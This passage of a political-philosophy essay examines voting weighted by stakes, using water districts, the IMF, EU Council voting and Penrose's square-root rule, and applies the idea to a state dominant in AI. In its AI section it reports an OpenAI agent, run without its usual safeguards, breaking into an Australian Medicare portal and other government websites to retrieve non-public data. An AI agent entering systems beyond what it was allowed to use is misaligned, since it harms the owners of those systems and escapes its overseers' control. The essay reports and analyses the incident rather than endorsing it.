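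The district weighted votes by assessed value for two different kinds of decision. Assessed value showed fairly well who would pay for a canal, but not who would suffer in a flood. Boswell's votes did not even measure its own interest in the flood, because its lease was on land outside the district. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would have required new weights for that decision, including some weight for Ellison's home. Douglas wanted the simpler remedy of giving tenants and residents a vote and counting everyone equally.

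Smallholders had one protection, which was that a new project needed the support of most landowners as well as most of the votes. The 190 smallest landowners, who had 2.34 per cent of the land, were enough to form a majority of landowners. Tenants had less protection, though Rehnquist suggested that they could bargain with their landlords for the right to cast the landlord's votes. He feared that if the law gave tenants votes directly, large landowners would grant short leases to loyal employees.

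In *Ball v. James* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception, by five votes to four, to Arizona's Salt River district, which included much of Phoenix. The district delivered water to landowners, who voted by the acre. It also sold electricity to about 240,000 customers, who had no vote unless they owned land. Electricity sales brought in 98 per cent of the district's income and had paid for about 83 per cent of the water system's costs over ten years.

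If votes should go to those who pay, the electricity customers should have had most of them. The majority answered that the customers were "simply buying electricity", whereas landowners had put up capital and pledged their land as security. But Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that about 88 per cent of the district's long-term debt was secured only by income from electricity. By then the landowners were risking little, and the customers were subsidising the landowners' water through electricity prices that no regulator controlled.

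Justice Lewis Powell, who joined the majority, was reassured that Arizona's legislature, which all citizens elected with equal votes, could change the rules. The legislature had recently added four directors whom landowners elected with one vote each. Countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund have no legislature elected in this way that could change the Fund's rules.

### Votes by economic size

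The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills, usually on condition that they change their policies. Each member pays in a sum called its quota. The Fund's Articles of Agreement give each member one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total, or about 0.03 per cent for each of the 191 members. Basic votes make up nearly all of Tuvalu's votes but almost none of Germany's.

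In the IMF, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, Japan and China about 6.1 per cent each, Germany 5.3 and India 2.6. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, but changing quotas or amending the Articles needs 85 per cent. All the other members together have 83.5 per cent, so the United States can block these changes alone. No other single member can, though Japan, China and Germany could together.

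The formula that guides IMF quotas gives half its weight to a country's economic output, 30 per cent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 per cent to the variability of its foreign receipts and capital flows, and 5 per cent to its reserves. Variability is the closest of these to a measure of vulnerability, because a country with unstable income from abroad is more likely to need a loan. But the formula measures variability as a sum of money, so a swing worth 1 per cent of a 20 trillion dollar economy counts a hundred times as much as a ruinous swing worth 20 per cent of a 10 billion dollar economy.

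Argentina, for years the Fund's largest borrower, has about 0.7 per cent of the votes. The conditions of a loan can affect pensions, fuel prices and taxes throughout the country. The main risk to the lending countries is that Argentina won't repay, but governments nearly always repay the Fund. Measured by well-being, Argentines surely have more at stake in their own loan than Americans do. Lenders still have an interest in how the Fund uses their money, and a Fund run by its borrowers might attract few lenders. As in Rehnquist's argument about the landowners, votes are partly a way of getting people to put up the money.

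The weights don't follow economic size very closely either. China produces roughly a sixth of the world's output but has about 6 per cent of the votes. The sixteenth general review of quotas, which the Fund's governors approved in December 2023, provided for every quota to rise by half, which would leave each member's share unchanged. Some members can gain a larger share only if others accept a smaller one, and the United States can veto any such change.

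### Why weight differs from power

Its veto gives the United States more power over some decisions than its 16.5 per cent of the votes suggests. A state's votes can also give it less power than their number suggests. When six states founded the European Economic Community in 1958, its Council of Ministers had 17 votes. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of them to pass by qualified majority.

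| State | Votes | Share of votes | Times decisive, out of 32 | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

For each state, the other five can divide into supporters and opponents in 32 ways. The state is decisive when its own vote settles the result. The Banzhaf index is the share of those divisions in which the state is decisive, and the last column compares the states on that basis. Luxembourg could change a result only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, but each of the others had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

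On paper, Luxembourg was the most over-represented member, with one vote for about 300,000 people, while West Germany had four for more than 50 million. Luxembourg's vote still made no difference. Some other decisions also needed the support of four states, and there Luxembourg could matter as the fourth state, though not because of its voting weight.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the gap between weight and power shrinks in large electorates. Luxembourg had no power because of a coincidence in the numbers, and such coincidences matter much less among a million voters, where someone with twice as many votes as her neighbour has about twice the chance of deciding the result. But this holds only if nobody has a large share of the total. If one voter has 51 per cent of the weight, everyone else has no power, however many they are. Boswell owned only about a third of the land in its district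 and could still choose most of the directors.

*Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies voting in Project Catalyst, which awards grants from the treasury of Cardano, a blockchain platform. Votes are weighted by how much of Cardano's currency, ada, each voter holds. Blockchain users call this holding a "stake", although it is a poor guide to how a grant would affect the holder's life. In the funding round the paper examines, about 7,050 addresses voted, a few of them with very large holdings. The median holding in the data was 3,604 ada and the largest was 182 million, about 50,000 times as much.

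One of this study's authors works for the Cardano Foundation, and a single holder supplied 92 per cent of the votes for the grant that helped to fund the study. But three other projects that the same holder supported got no funding, and another project won with more than 500 million votes without the largest holder's support.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule that converts holdings into weights, and then requires a fixed share of the total weight to pass a proposal, can make power proportional to holdings in every case. Suppose five voters hold 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 units. If their weights equal their holdings, the largest voter decides everything under majority rule. If the weights are the square roots of the holdings, the largest voter has half the power, the smallest has none, and the other three have a sixth each despite their different holdings. The largest voter can also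 get around the square root by splitting her holding between two accounts of 300, which raises her chance of being decisive from 75 to 87.5 per cent.

In simulations with holdings that resembled Catalyst's, power came closest to matching holdings when a project needed about half of the total weight. A Catalyst project needs only about 7 per cent, because there are more than 1,600 proposals and most voters support few of them. A holder with 4 per cent can therefore provide more than half of what a project needs. But the simulated electorates had only 30 to 80 voters, so they don't show how large the gap between power and holdings is among 7,050 voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply should be stronger for an electorate of that size.

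### Does money replace vulnerability?

Land values, IMF quotas and holdings of ada all measure money. In the water districts and at the IMF, people with little money but a lot to lose had few votes or none. One might conclude that weighting votes by stake will always end up weighting them by wealth.

None of these organisations started with a measure of vulnerability and then abandoned it. Landowners and lending governments put up money and got control in return, and Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, tied votes to investment. The Global Fund, by contrast, reserves a board seat for communities living with the diseases it fights. These are only a handful of organisations, most of them set up to raise or spend money, so we can't infer from them how often influence would end up following money if a government set out to measure harm.

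Existing weighted votes show that money is a poor measure of vulnerability but much easier to count. California already had assessors to value land, but nobody had a figure for how much a flood would harm Ellison. The IMF also shows how hard it can be to correct a measure once those who benefit from it can block the change.

### Delegates who vote for whole countries

At the IMF and in the Council of Ministers, each country casts all its votes the same way. If foreigners had weighted votes and their governments cast them, someone would have to decide how many votes each government gets.

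In 1946, when the United Nations was new, Lionel Penrose argued that a delegate's voting power should rise with the square root of the population represented. Suppose one country has a million people and another has a hundred million, everyone has the same stake, and each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. Under his rule, the larger country's delegate should have ten times the power of the smaller country's, rather than a hundred times.

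His argument assumes that people form their opinions independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. The two sides in each country will then be nearly equal. The average margin is about 800 people in the smaller country and 8,000 in the larger, only ten times as many. One citizen's chance of deciding the national result is about 1 in 1,250 in the smaller country and 1 in 12,500 in the larger. If the larger country's delegate has ten times the power, citizens of both countries have the same indirect influence.

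*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) extends the argument to choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. In its model, each delegate adopts the position of the median voter at home. When opinions are independent, the median of a large population is usually close to the middle, so a large country's delegate often holds the position a majority settles on. This already favours large countries, so weights based on the square root of population are enough to give citizens equal influence.

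But people in the same country usually share newspapers, schools and economic interests, so their opinions are not independent. Kurz and colleagues find that even moderate divisions along national lines are enough to make a nearly proportional rule the fair one. Maaser and Napel (2009) also find that a proportional rule does better than square-root rules when something shifts opinion throughout a country. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, recalculate the best weights for voters who influence one another.

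To see why this matters, take the extreme case in which everyone within each country agrees, and eleven countries of a million people each oppose the country of a hundred million. The 11 million people would win by 11 to 10 under square-root weights, but lose by 100 to 11 if weights were proportional to population.

The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how divided countries are. Maaser and Napel ask which of these divisions a constitution should take into account if the people writing it choose as though they did not know which country they would live in. Actual governments know which country they represent. Polish leaders invoked Penrose's rule while negotiating the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, and Kurz and colleagues regard this as a notorious example of politicians using the rule because it suits them.

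In the dispute over the dam, opinion divides almost entirely by country, so Penrose's assumption fails. Weights proportional to population would give the delegate for the million citizens a thousand times as many votes as the delegate for the thousand farmers. Square-root weights would help the farmers by reducing this ratio to about 32, but both rules treat everyone's stake as equal, so neither gives the farmers extra weight for what they would lose.

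If stakes differ, Penrose's reasoning suggests that each delegate should have votes equal to her people's net stake, which is the total on one side minus the total on the other. If each farmer would lose 10,000 units, the farmers' delegate would have ten million votes, against one million for the citizens' delegate. But suppose 460 of the farmers hope to sell their land, and each would gain as much from the dam as each of the other 540 would lose. The farmers' net stake against the dam would be only 800,000, so by Brighouse and Fleurbaey's standard the dam should go ahead. A delegate who still cast ten million votes would stop it. Letting each farmer vote separately would avoid this mistake, because nobody would have to know in advance how the farmers were divided.

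## Whether citizens keep a special claim

Citizens of the country building the dam outnumber the farmers upstream by a thousand to one. But when a decision affects people all over the world, foreigners outnumber citizens, because every country has far more people outside it than inside. If votes were proportional to stakes, citizens could then lose control of their own government's decisions.

Let Nc be the number of citizens and Sc their average stake, and let Nf and Sf be the same figures for foreigners. Then

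citizens' share of the weight = NcSc / (NcSc + NfSf)

Citizens hold more than half of the weight only if the ratio of the average citizen's stake to the average foreigner's (Sc/Sf) is greater than the ratio of foreigners to citizens (Nf/Nc). For example, if foreigners outnumber citizens by five to one, the average citizen must have more than five times as much at stake as the average foreigner.

The United States has about 350 million people in a world of about 8.3 billion, so foreigners outnumber Americans by about 23 to one (counting every US resident as a citizen).

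| Average American stake, compared with the average foreign stake | Americans' share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4% |
| 10 times as large | 31% |
| 23 times as large | 50% |
| 100 times as large | 81% |
| 10,000 times as large | 99.8% |

Indians would need less than five times the average foreign stake to hold half of the weight, but Swedes would need about 780 times.

The average foreign stake counts billions of people who have nothing at stake. Suppose a decision gives every American 2 units, takes 100 units from each of ten million foreigners and affects nobody else. The average foreign stake is then about an eighth of a unit, but Americans hold just 41 per cent of the weight. A minority share can also be enough to win. If Americans hold 31 per cent and all vote the same way, while the foreign weight splits 60 to 40 against them, the Americans win with about 58 per cent.

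On most questions a government decides, such as schools, bus routes and marriage law, the average citizen probably has thousands of times as much at stake as the average foreigner. Votes weighted by stakes would therefore leave these questions almost entirely to citizens. A special claim for citizens, to more weight than their stakes give them, would matter mainly on questions where foreigners have much of the total stake.

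### Obeying the laws and paying for them

Citizens have to obey their government's laws and pay its taxes, and most foreigners do neither. Miller (2020) argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a vote gives people some protection against domination by the government whose laws shape their lives.

Much of this argument shows only that citizens have a large stake, which the weights already count. A citizen whose taxes rise, for example, has less money. The argument also fits residents better than citizens, since settled immigrants obey the same laws and pay the same taxes. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, points out that permanent residents in democracies now have almost all the legal rights of citizens except some political ones. He thinks settled immigrants should have easy access to citizenship, partly so that they can share in decisions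 that continually affect their lives.

However, vote weights can't capture one reason for giving citizens a special claim. Suppose the world votes on a tax that takes 1,000 dollars from every American and gives 500 dollars to each of the 700 million poorest people. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an American with 50,000 dollars loses about 0.02 units and someone living on 1,000 dollars gains about 0.4. With votes weighted by stakes, the tax passes by about 40 to 1 even if every American opposes it.

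Carens distinguishes the question of who has the right to make a decision from whether the decision is just. The tax may be very good, and Americans may even have a duty to pay it, but someone can accept both and still deny that the recipients may impose it. Citizens' objection to foreigners commanding their money or labour doesn't depend on how much the citizens would lose, so giving them influence in proportion to that loss does not answer it.

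This is a good reason for citizens to control their own taxes and military service, but it does much less to justify control over harm abroad. The farmers want only to keep their fields, not to spend the citizens' money, and paying for something doesn't entitle citizens to destroy other people's property with it.

### Decisions that belong together

A parliament makes many decisions over many years, and Miller argues that this helps to make members equal. A minority loses any single vote, but on his account each person can expect to influence results in her favour more often than not over a long series. If five people form their opinions independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, each of them is on the winning side about 69 per cent of the time. In a large electorate under the same assumptions, the figure is barely above half. A voter may also be on the winning side without having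 influenced the result.

A stable electorate also makes bargains possible. One district might accept a prison this year because it expects a hospital next year. If different people decide about the hospital, they have no reason to keep the bargain. The ability to bargain is a separate reason to keep the electorate stable. Weights reset for each vote can't account for it, because they reflect each person's stake in one decision, while the group benefits from bargaining over a whole series of decisions.

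But this argument supports a stable electorate rather than a national one, since foreigners with permanent seats in a parliament could also make and keep bargains. Miller himself says that equality fails if the same majority always wins, so boundaries should enclose people with connected interests. He borrows Christiano's idea of a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks existing states are often the best place to look for such connections, and cites the political theorist Sarah Song, who argues that the state should set the limits of the demos.

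The farmers have no such series in which they could win later. They lose their fields this year, and the building country doesn't owe them a hospital next year. Miller would consider merging two units if neither could make decisions without significantly affecting the other. That doesn't quite fit the dam either, because the farmers depend on the building country much more than it depends on them. Merging the two countries with one vote per person would leave the farmers a permanent minority. The argument from a lasting project is therefore a good reason for citizens to run their schools and hospitals together, but a weak reason to let them decide alone about someone else's river.

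### Solidarity and trust

Miller thinks democracy also needs solidarity, for practical reasons. People are more willing to obey laws they voted against if they respect the people who voted for them and expect those people to do the same. They are also more likely to look for policies that everyone can accept. If foreign votes destroyed this trust, citizens might stop complying with decisions, and democracy would work less well for everyone. Solidarity is not a stake in any particular decision, so this too is a separate reason.

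How many foreigners a solidarity requirement excludes depends on where solidarity comes from. Miller describes a debate in which some theorists think almost any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating politically, while others think people must first share something, such as a culture. If the former are right, excluding foreigners prevents the solidarity that would justify including them. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, suggests that national affinity is at most a proxy for mutual trust, common interests and mutual understanding. On her view, two friendly neighbouring countries might meet the conditions for shared democracy better than one country whose citizens hate each other.

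Making the vote depend on trust is also dangerous, because a majority could then exclude any group by refusing to trust it.

Even a united people may treat outsiders badly. In Arrhenius's hypothetical referendum on nuclear tests, American voters could choose the site beside the Mexican border because they care about the Americans in Nevada. Solidarity helps citizens share burdens fairly among themselves, but it can also help them agree to shift those burdens onto foreigners.

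### Responsibility for what the state does

Citizens may have a further claim because they answer for their state's actions. Suppose the dam bursts and floods a third country. The country that built it would pay compensation out of taxes, and people abroad might blame its citizens for electing the government that built it badly. It would seem unfair to hold citizens responsible if foreign voters had forced the project on them.

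The weights can include the expected cost of compensation as part of each citizen's stake, but not responsibility itself, because a citizen may share the blame for a policy that leaves her no worse off. However, the argument from responsibility partly assumes the control it is supposed to justify. Citizens are responsible for the dam largely because they can decide whether to build it. If foreigners shared that power, they should share the responsibility too.

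The argument is right that proportional voting leaves out who must deal with the consequences of a decision. If foreigners could vote for the country to build a nuclear reactor, they might use the electricity and leave its citizens to clean up after an accident. A fair rule would make the foreign voters, or their governments, pay part of the cost. When foreigners only stop a project, they leave citizens less to clean up, although the citizens still lose the project's benefits.

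Responsibility is a poor reason for citizens to decide alone about harm to the farmers. If citizens must answer to the farmers for flooding their land, they have a reason to listen to the farmers before doing it.

### An accident of birth

Cosmopolitans reply to all these arguments that most people get their citizenship from where they were born or who their parents are. A child born just upstream of the border did nothing to deserve less power than a child born just downstream. Carens makes a related argument about the whole system of states. If all human beings have equal moral worth, he argues, institutions should be compatible with that equality. But he thinks the present order serves people in rich democracies much more than it serves most others, and that these states help preserve it by controlling immigration.

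This is a strong objection to treating citizenship as an inherited privilege. It is weaker against the claims that people acquire by living together, because those depend on what happens after birth. Carens himself supports giving citizenship at birth to the children of settled residents, since we can expect them to grow up as members of the community. People may also have special duties to parents they didn't choose, though those duties don't excuse flooding someone else's field.

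The objection also doesn't directly support giving foreigners a vote. In the just world that Carens describes, economic differences between countries would be much smaller and people would be largely free to live where they chose. That would help someone who wants to leave a poor country. But a farmer would have to leave her farm, move to the country building the dam and become a citizen there to get a vote on it.

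Valentini uses her own experience to show that stakes and birth are not the only grounds for a claim to vote. In 2016 she was an Italian living in Britain, and could vote neither in the referendum on leaving the European Union nor in the American presidential election. She thought the American election mattered more, because she could leave Britain but nobody could escape a Trump presidency. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. She had moved to Britain on the assumption that she would keep her rights as a European citizen, and the referendum could change those rights without giving her a vote. If she is right, people can acquire a claim to vote by relying on a promise, even if they are not citizens and have more at stake elsewhere.

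Valentini's other explanation is that Britain could easily have included long-term European residents, while letting everyone affected by an American election vote in it would be impracticable. She infers that the United States cannot have wronged her by leaving her out. This seems too generous to powerful states. It implies that the more foreigners a state affected, the harder it would be to include them all, and the less it could wrong them by excluding them. A country that can't hold an election for eight billion people might still admit a few hundred foreign delegates, or hear foreigners on a few decisions. Valentini partly allows for this, because she thinks political decisions should nearly always take affected interests into account and that the best way to do so depends on the circumstances.

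### What a compromise would concede

The smallest concession would be to consider foreigners' interests without giving them votes. Miller thinks this is usually all that outsiders can demand, though they should sometimes have a right to be consulted and, more rarely, a place in the body that decides. He points out that job applicants have a lot at stake but should not sit on the selection committee, and that employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help award it.

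These examples are convincing because whoever decides is supposed to be impartial. The citizens who want the dam's electricity are more like a firm that can award itself the contract. Its competitors would hardly be satisfied with a promise to give their bids due consideration. So the examples support giving the decision to an impartial body at least as well as they support leaving it to citizens alone.

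Guaranteeing citizens a minimum share of the voting weight would let foreigners vote while limiting how far they could outweigh citizens. If citizens always had at least half of the weight, they could not lose when they all agreed, so foreigners could be decisive only on questions that divided citizens. For example, if citizens split 55 to 45 in favour of a measure, foreigners could still defeat it if they opposed it by more than 55 to 45. Any minimum below half would allow foreigners to outvote united citizens. With a minimum of one-third, citizens who all agreed would also need a quarter of the foreign weight to win. The farmers could therefore still stop the dam if they voted together, although the citizens' share would have risen from one-eleventh to one-third.

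A minimum share for citizens usually helps them where their special claim is weakest. It changes nothing on schools and bus routes, where they already have nearly all the weight, and raises their share only when most of the stake lies abroad. The tax on Americans is an exception, because most of the stake lies with poor foreigners but the vote would decide what happens to the citizens' own money. A minimum share would treat this tax and the dam the same way.

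One could instead let foreigners use their weighted votes to stop measures that harm them, but not to make citizens pay for benefits abroad. This would protect both the farmers' fields and the Americans' taxes, but it depends on distinguishing harming people from failing to help them, which is easy in those two cases but harder in others. If a factory has polluted a river for thirty years, ordering it to stop would cost the citizens money, so foreigners must be able to demand some changes as well as prevent them. And if the country refuses to export a medicine that only it can make, people will disagree about whether it is harming the sick abroad or failing to help them.

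Another compromise is to give foreigners votes only on decisions with large effects abroad. Citizens would keep the rest of their common project but concede that it doesn't entitle them to settle those decisions alone. This sets another significance threshold, which governments could evade by hiding the dam in a national energy budget. Foreigners might then have to choose between having no vote on the dam and voting on the whole budget, including spending that concerns only citizens.

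A group of states could also let one another's citizens elect some members of their parliaments. Blatter, Näsström and colleagues debate this proposal, made by Joachim Blatter, in *Let me vote in your country*. Blatter and Schulz (2026), in *Reconciling Centres and Peripheries in Europe*, develop a version for the European Union. Citizens would have votes and representatives in several member states, and the parliaments of the most powerful states would include more outsiders than the parliaments of peripheral states.

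A few foreign seats can change the result when a country's own representatives are closely divided. If they split 153 to 147, ten foreign members who vote with the minority reverse the outcome. They make no difference if the split is 200 to 100, so they probably couldn't stop a popular dam. In the online debate published by GLOBALCIT, a research network on citizenship, one critic also objects that national parliaments differ in status, so a seat in one may be worth less than a seat in another. The exchange of seats is based on the idea that citizens needn't govern alone, but it gives foreigners votes because their own states offer votes in return. A country that other countries hardly affect therefore has little reason to take part.

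Miller separates the question of who decides from the questions of where a decision applies and which issues the body may decide, so he would not always start by changing who votes. Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and this doesn't make Oxford undemocratic. Similarly, the building country could accept Goodin's limit on flooding its neighbour's land, or move decisions about the river to a joint body in which both governments had to agree. Its citizens would no longer control the river alone, but they would not have to share their parliament with foreigners, and the bargains and trust within each country could survive. The farmers would again rely on their own government, whose bargaining power would depend on how badly the building country needed its agreement.

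## Stakes in the decisions of a state dominant in AI

The country building the dam has power over one river valley beyond its border, but people almost everywhere would be unable to escape the power of a state dominant in AI. A state needs more than the best AI models to have such power. If it holds a model back and a rival releases an equally good one a month later, its decision makes little difference to anyone abroad.

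### How far ahead the United States is

American AI developers lead Chinese ones by months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from late November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap between two slightly older models at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

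In October, however, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the best Chinese models were within about 3 per cent of their American rivals. Such percentages depend heavily on which tests are used, and Artificial Analysis has recently added some on which Chinese models do worse.

For much ordinary work, the gap between American and Chinese models hardly matters. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of the article, the work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Polsia, a San Francisco company, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a Chinese model.

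American decisions affect how fast China advances in AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. It also notes that most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, which gives people abroad an alternative the United States can't easily take away.

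The United States does not have full dominance in AI. A company in Nairobi can use a Chinese model instead of buying American AI, but it can't opt out of what American AI systems do to its computers.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government emails and text messages, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The agent then found a way into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

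OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, and Australia for the last nine days.

OpenAI agents entered at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and the company notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to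 appear. Kwon said the company had waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australians might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not written to them.

Australians had almost nothing at stake if stakes are measured by what happened. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But nobody knew the outcome when OpenAI decided how closely to supervise its agents, so the weight given to Australians in that decision would have to reflect what might have happened. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* estimates that one catastrophic cyber incident could cost the economy 35 billion Australian dollars, about 1.3 per cent of national output. If loose supervision added a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident, the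 expected loss would be 35 million dollars, or about 1.25 dollars per Australian.

OpenAI also decided when to tell Australia. Australians had much more at stake in that decision than the company did, because they had a vulnerable portal to repair and OpenAI gained only time to investigate. Even a large share of the votes would not have helped them, because they did not know that a decision was being made.

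OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government about such breaches (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). On 12 October, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see them early (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). That condition would not apply to a model trained in California.

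On 10 November, Albanese announced a safety regulator and compulsory reporting, which he plans to put into law in 2027. His government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. It remains unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

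The committee's final report goes further and recommends evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. It suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through an international network of safety institutes. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in its summary of the report, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), that these recommendations do not change the law. If parliament adopted them, Australians would have more information and a right to complain, but still no say in what an American company decides or what the American government permits.

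### Releasing a dangerous model

For the rest of this section, suppose that one state is fully dominant in AI. Every other country would need many years to build comparable systems, so none could take this state's place if it held back. The state has 350 million citizens in a world of 8.3 billion people. All the stakes below are invented.

The state must decide whether to allow the release of a model that is very good at both writing software and breaking into computers. People everywhere would gain from better software but would also face some risk of attacks on hospitals, banks and power stations. Rich countries would gain more because they use more software.

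| Group | People | Gain each | Expected loss each | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 350 million | 3 | 1 | 0.7 billion for release |
| People in other rich countries | 2 billion | 2 | 1 | 2 billion for release |
| Everyone else | 5.95 billion | 0.5 | 1 | 3 billion against |

The release fails by about 52 per cent to 48. Citizens have 12 per cent of the weight, but they come close to winning because two billion foreigners agree with them. If officials put the expected loss in poorer countries at 0.9 instead of 1, the votes against it fall to 2.4 billion and the release goes ahead.

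People in poorer countries could reduce their losses by defending themselves better. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government has told its agencies they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic weaknesses first. Suppose poorer countries followed this advice and halved their expected loss to 0.5. Their gains and losses would then cancel out, and they would have no votes. That would be fair if protection were free. But if they had to cut spending on schools to pay for it, they would lose that money as well as their say over the model that made the protection necessary.

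The weights also leave out whether anyone can change the decision later. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a committee of British MPs heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. A state that holds a model back can release it next year, but it can't get the model back once people have downloaded it. Officials could count the value of keeping this choice open as part of each person's stake, though they would have to estimate that value.

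Full dominance makes these stakes much larger. If a rival were going to release a similar model in six months anyway, people's stakes would be limited to what they could do in those six months, such as repairing their systems.

### Automating jobs abroad

Now suppose the state must decide whether to let its companies sell AI that can replace call-centre workers and bookkeepers. Fifty million workers abroad would lose their jobs and be worse off by 40 units each. The state's citizens would gain 2 units each from profits and cheaper services, and the other 7.9 billion people abroad would gain 0.2 each.

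The workers have 2 billion votes, or 47 per cent of the total. The citizens have 0.7 billion and the other foreigners about 1.6 billion, so automation goes ahead by 2.3 billion to 2 billion. Most of the votes that defeat the workers come from other foreigners, including the workers' own neighbours, who each gain very little.

The result changes if the ballot includes a third option, in which citizens give up half of their gain to compensate the workers. There are seven citizens for every worker, so if money is worth five times as much to a worker as to a citizen, each citizen loses 1 unit and each worker gains 35 compared with automation without compensation. The third option beats uncompensated automation by 1.75 billion votes to 0.35 billion. It also beats a ban on automation by about 1.9 billion to 0.25 billion, since each worker loses only 5 units compared with a ban. The proportional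 rule works well for the workers in this case, provided someone puts compensation on the ballot.

Citizens may object that foreigners are voting to spend their money, but this objection is weaker here than it was against the tax for the world's poor, because the payment covers losses that the citizens' own companies caused. Someone could still compare these companies to the baker who ruins her rival. But a government can tax the baker and retrain the rival, while a country that loses a million call-centre jobs would find it much harder to tax a company on another continent.

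As things stand, the workers have less at stake in American decisions than this example suggests. If the United States banned such sales, employers could buy Chinese models, as Polsia did, and many of the jobs would disappear anyway.

### When everyone's life is at risk

Finally, suppose the state can continue developing more powerful AI or stop. Continuing carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on earth, and each person would lose 1,000 units if she died, so her expected loss is 10 units. Leaving benefits aside, everyone therefore has ten votes, and the state's citizens together have about 4 per cent of all votes, equal to their share of the world's population.

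Weighting votes by stake seemed to avoid Goodin's worldwide electorate, but here it requires one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can accept this, since the stakes in this decision really are equal. The whole world also wouldn't vote on everything, since the dam would still be decided mainly by the farmers and the citizens who want its electricity. But a dominant state would have to give up control of perhaps the most important decision it could make.

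One reply is that people's stakes aren't equal. A 20-year-old has perhaps six times as many years to lose as an 80-year-old, so counting years would give more weight to countries with young populations. This difference matters, but it is small compared with the one between the farmers and the citizens in the dam case.

The benefits of continuing could differ much more. Suppose each citizen would gain 30 units and each foreigner 5. The weights then depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

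| Chance of catastrophe | Citizen's stake | Foreigner's stake | Citizens' share of weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +29 | +4 | 24% | Everyone votes to continue |
| 0.5% | +25 | 0 | 100% | Continue |
| 1% | +20 | −5 | 15% | Stop |
| 3% | 0 | −25 | 0% | Stop |
| 10% | −70 | −95 | 3% | Everyone votes to stop |

So unequal benefits keep the weights unequal, unless the risk is so large that the benefits hardly matter. In that case nobody has a selfish reason to continue, and everyone who accepts the official estimate of the risk would vote the same way.

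But the table's result at 0.5 per cent is hard to accept. Foreigners have no votes on a decision that could kill them, because their expected gains exactly match their expected losses. A foreigner has no vote even if she thinks the official estimate is too low or does not want to gamble with her life for a better income.

Because human extinction would prevent all later lives, counting future generations makes votes nearly equal again, even when people disagree. If each person received 1,000 extra votes on behalf of future people, in line with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme, a citizen would have 1,020 votes and a foreigner 1,005 at a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Citizens would again have about 4 per cent of the total votes, although they would gain from continuing and foreigners would lose.

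### A veto instead of a vote

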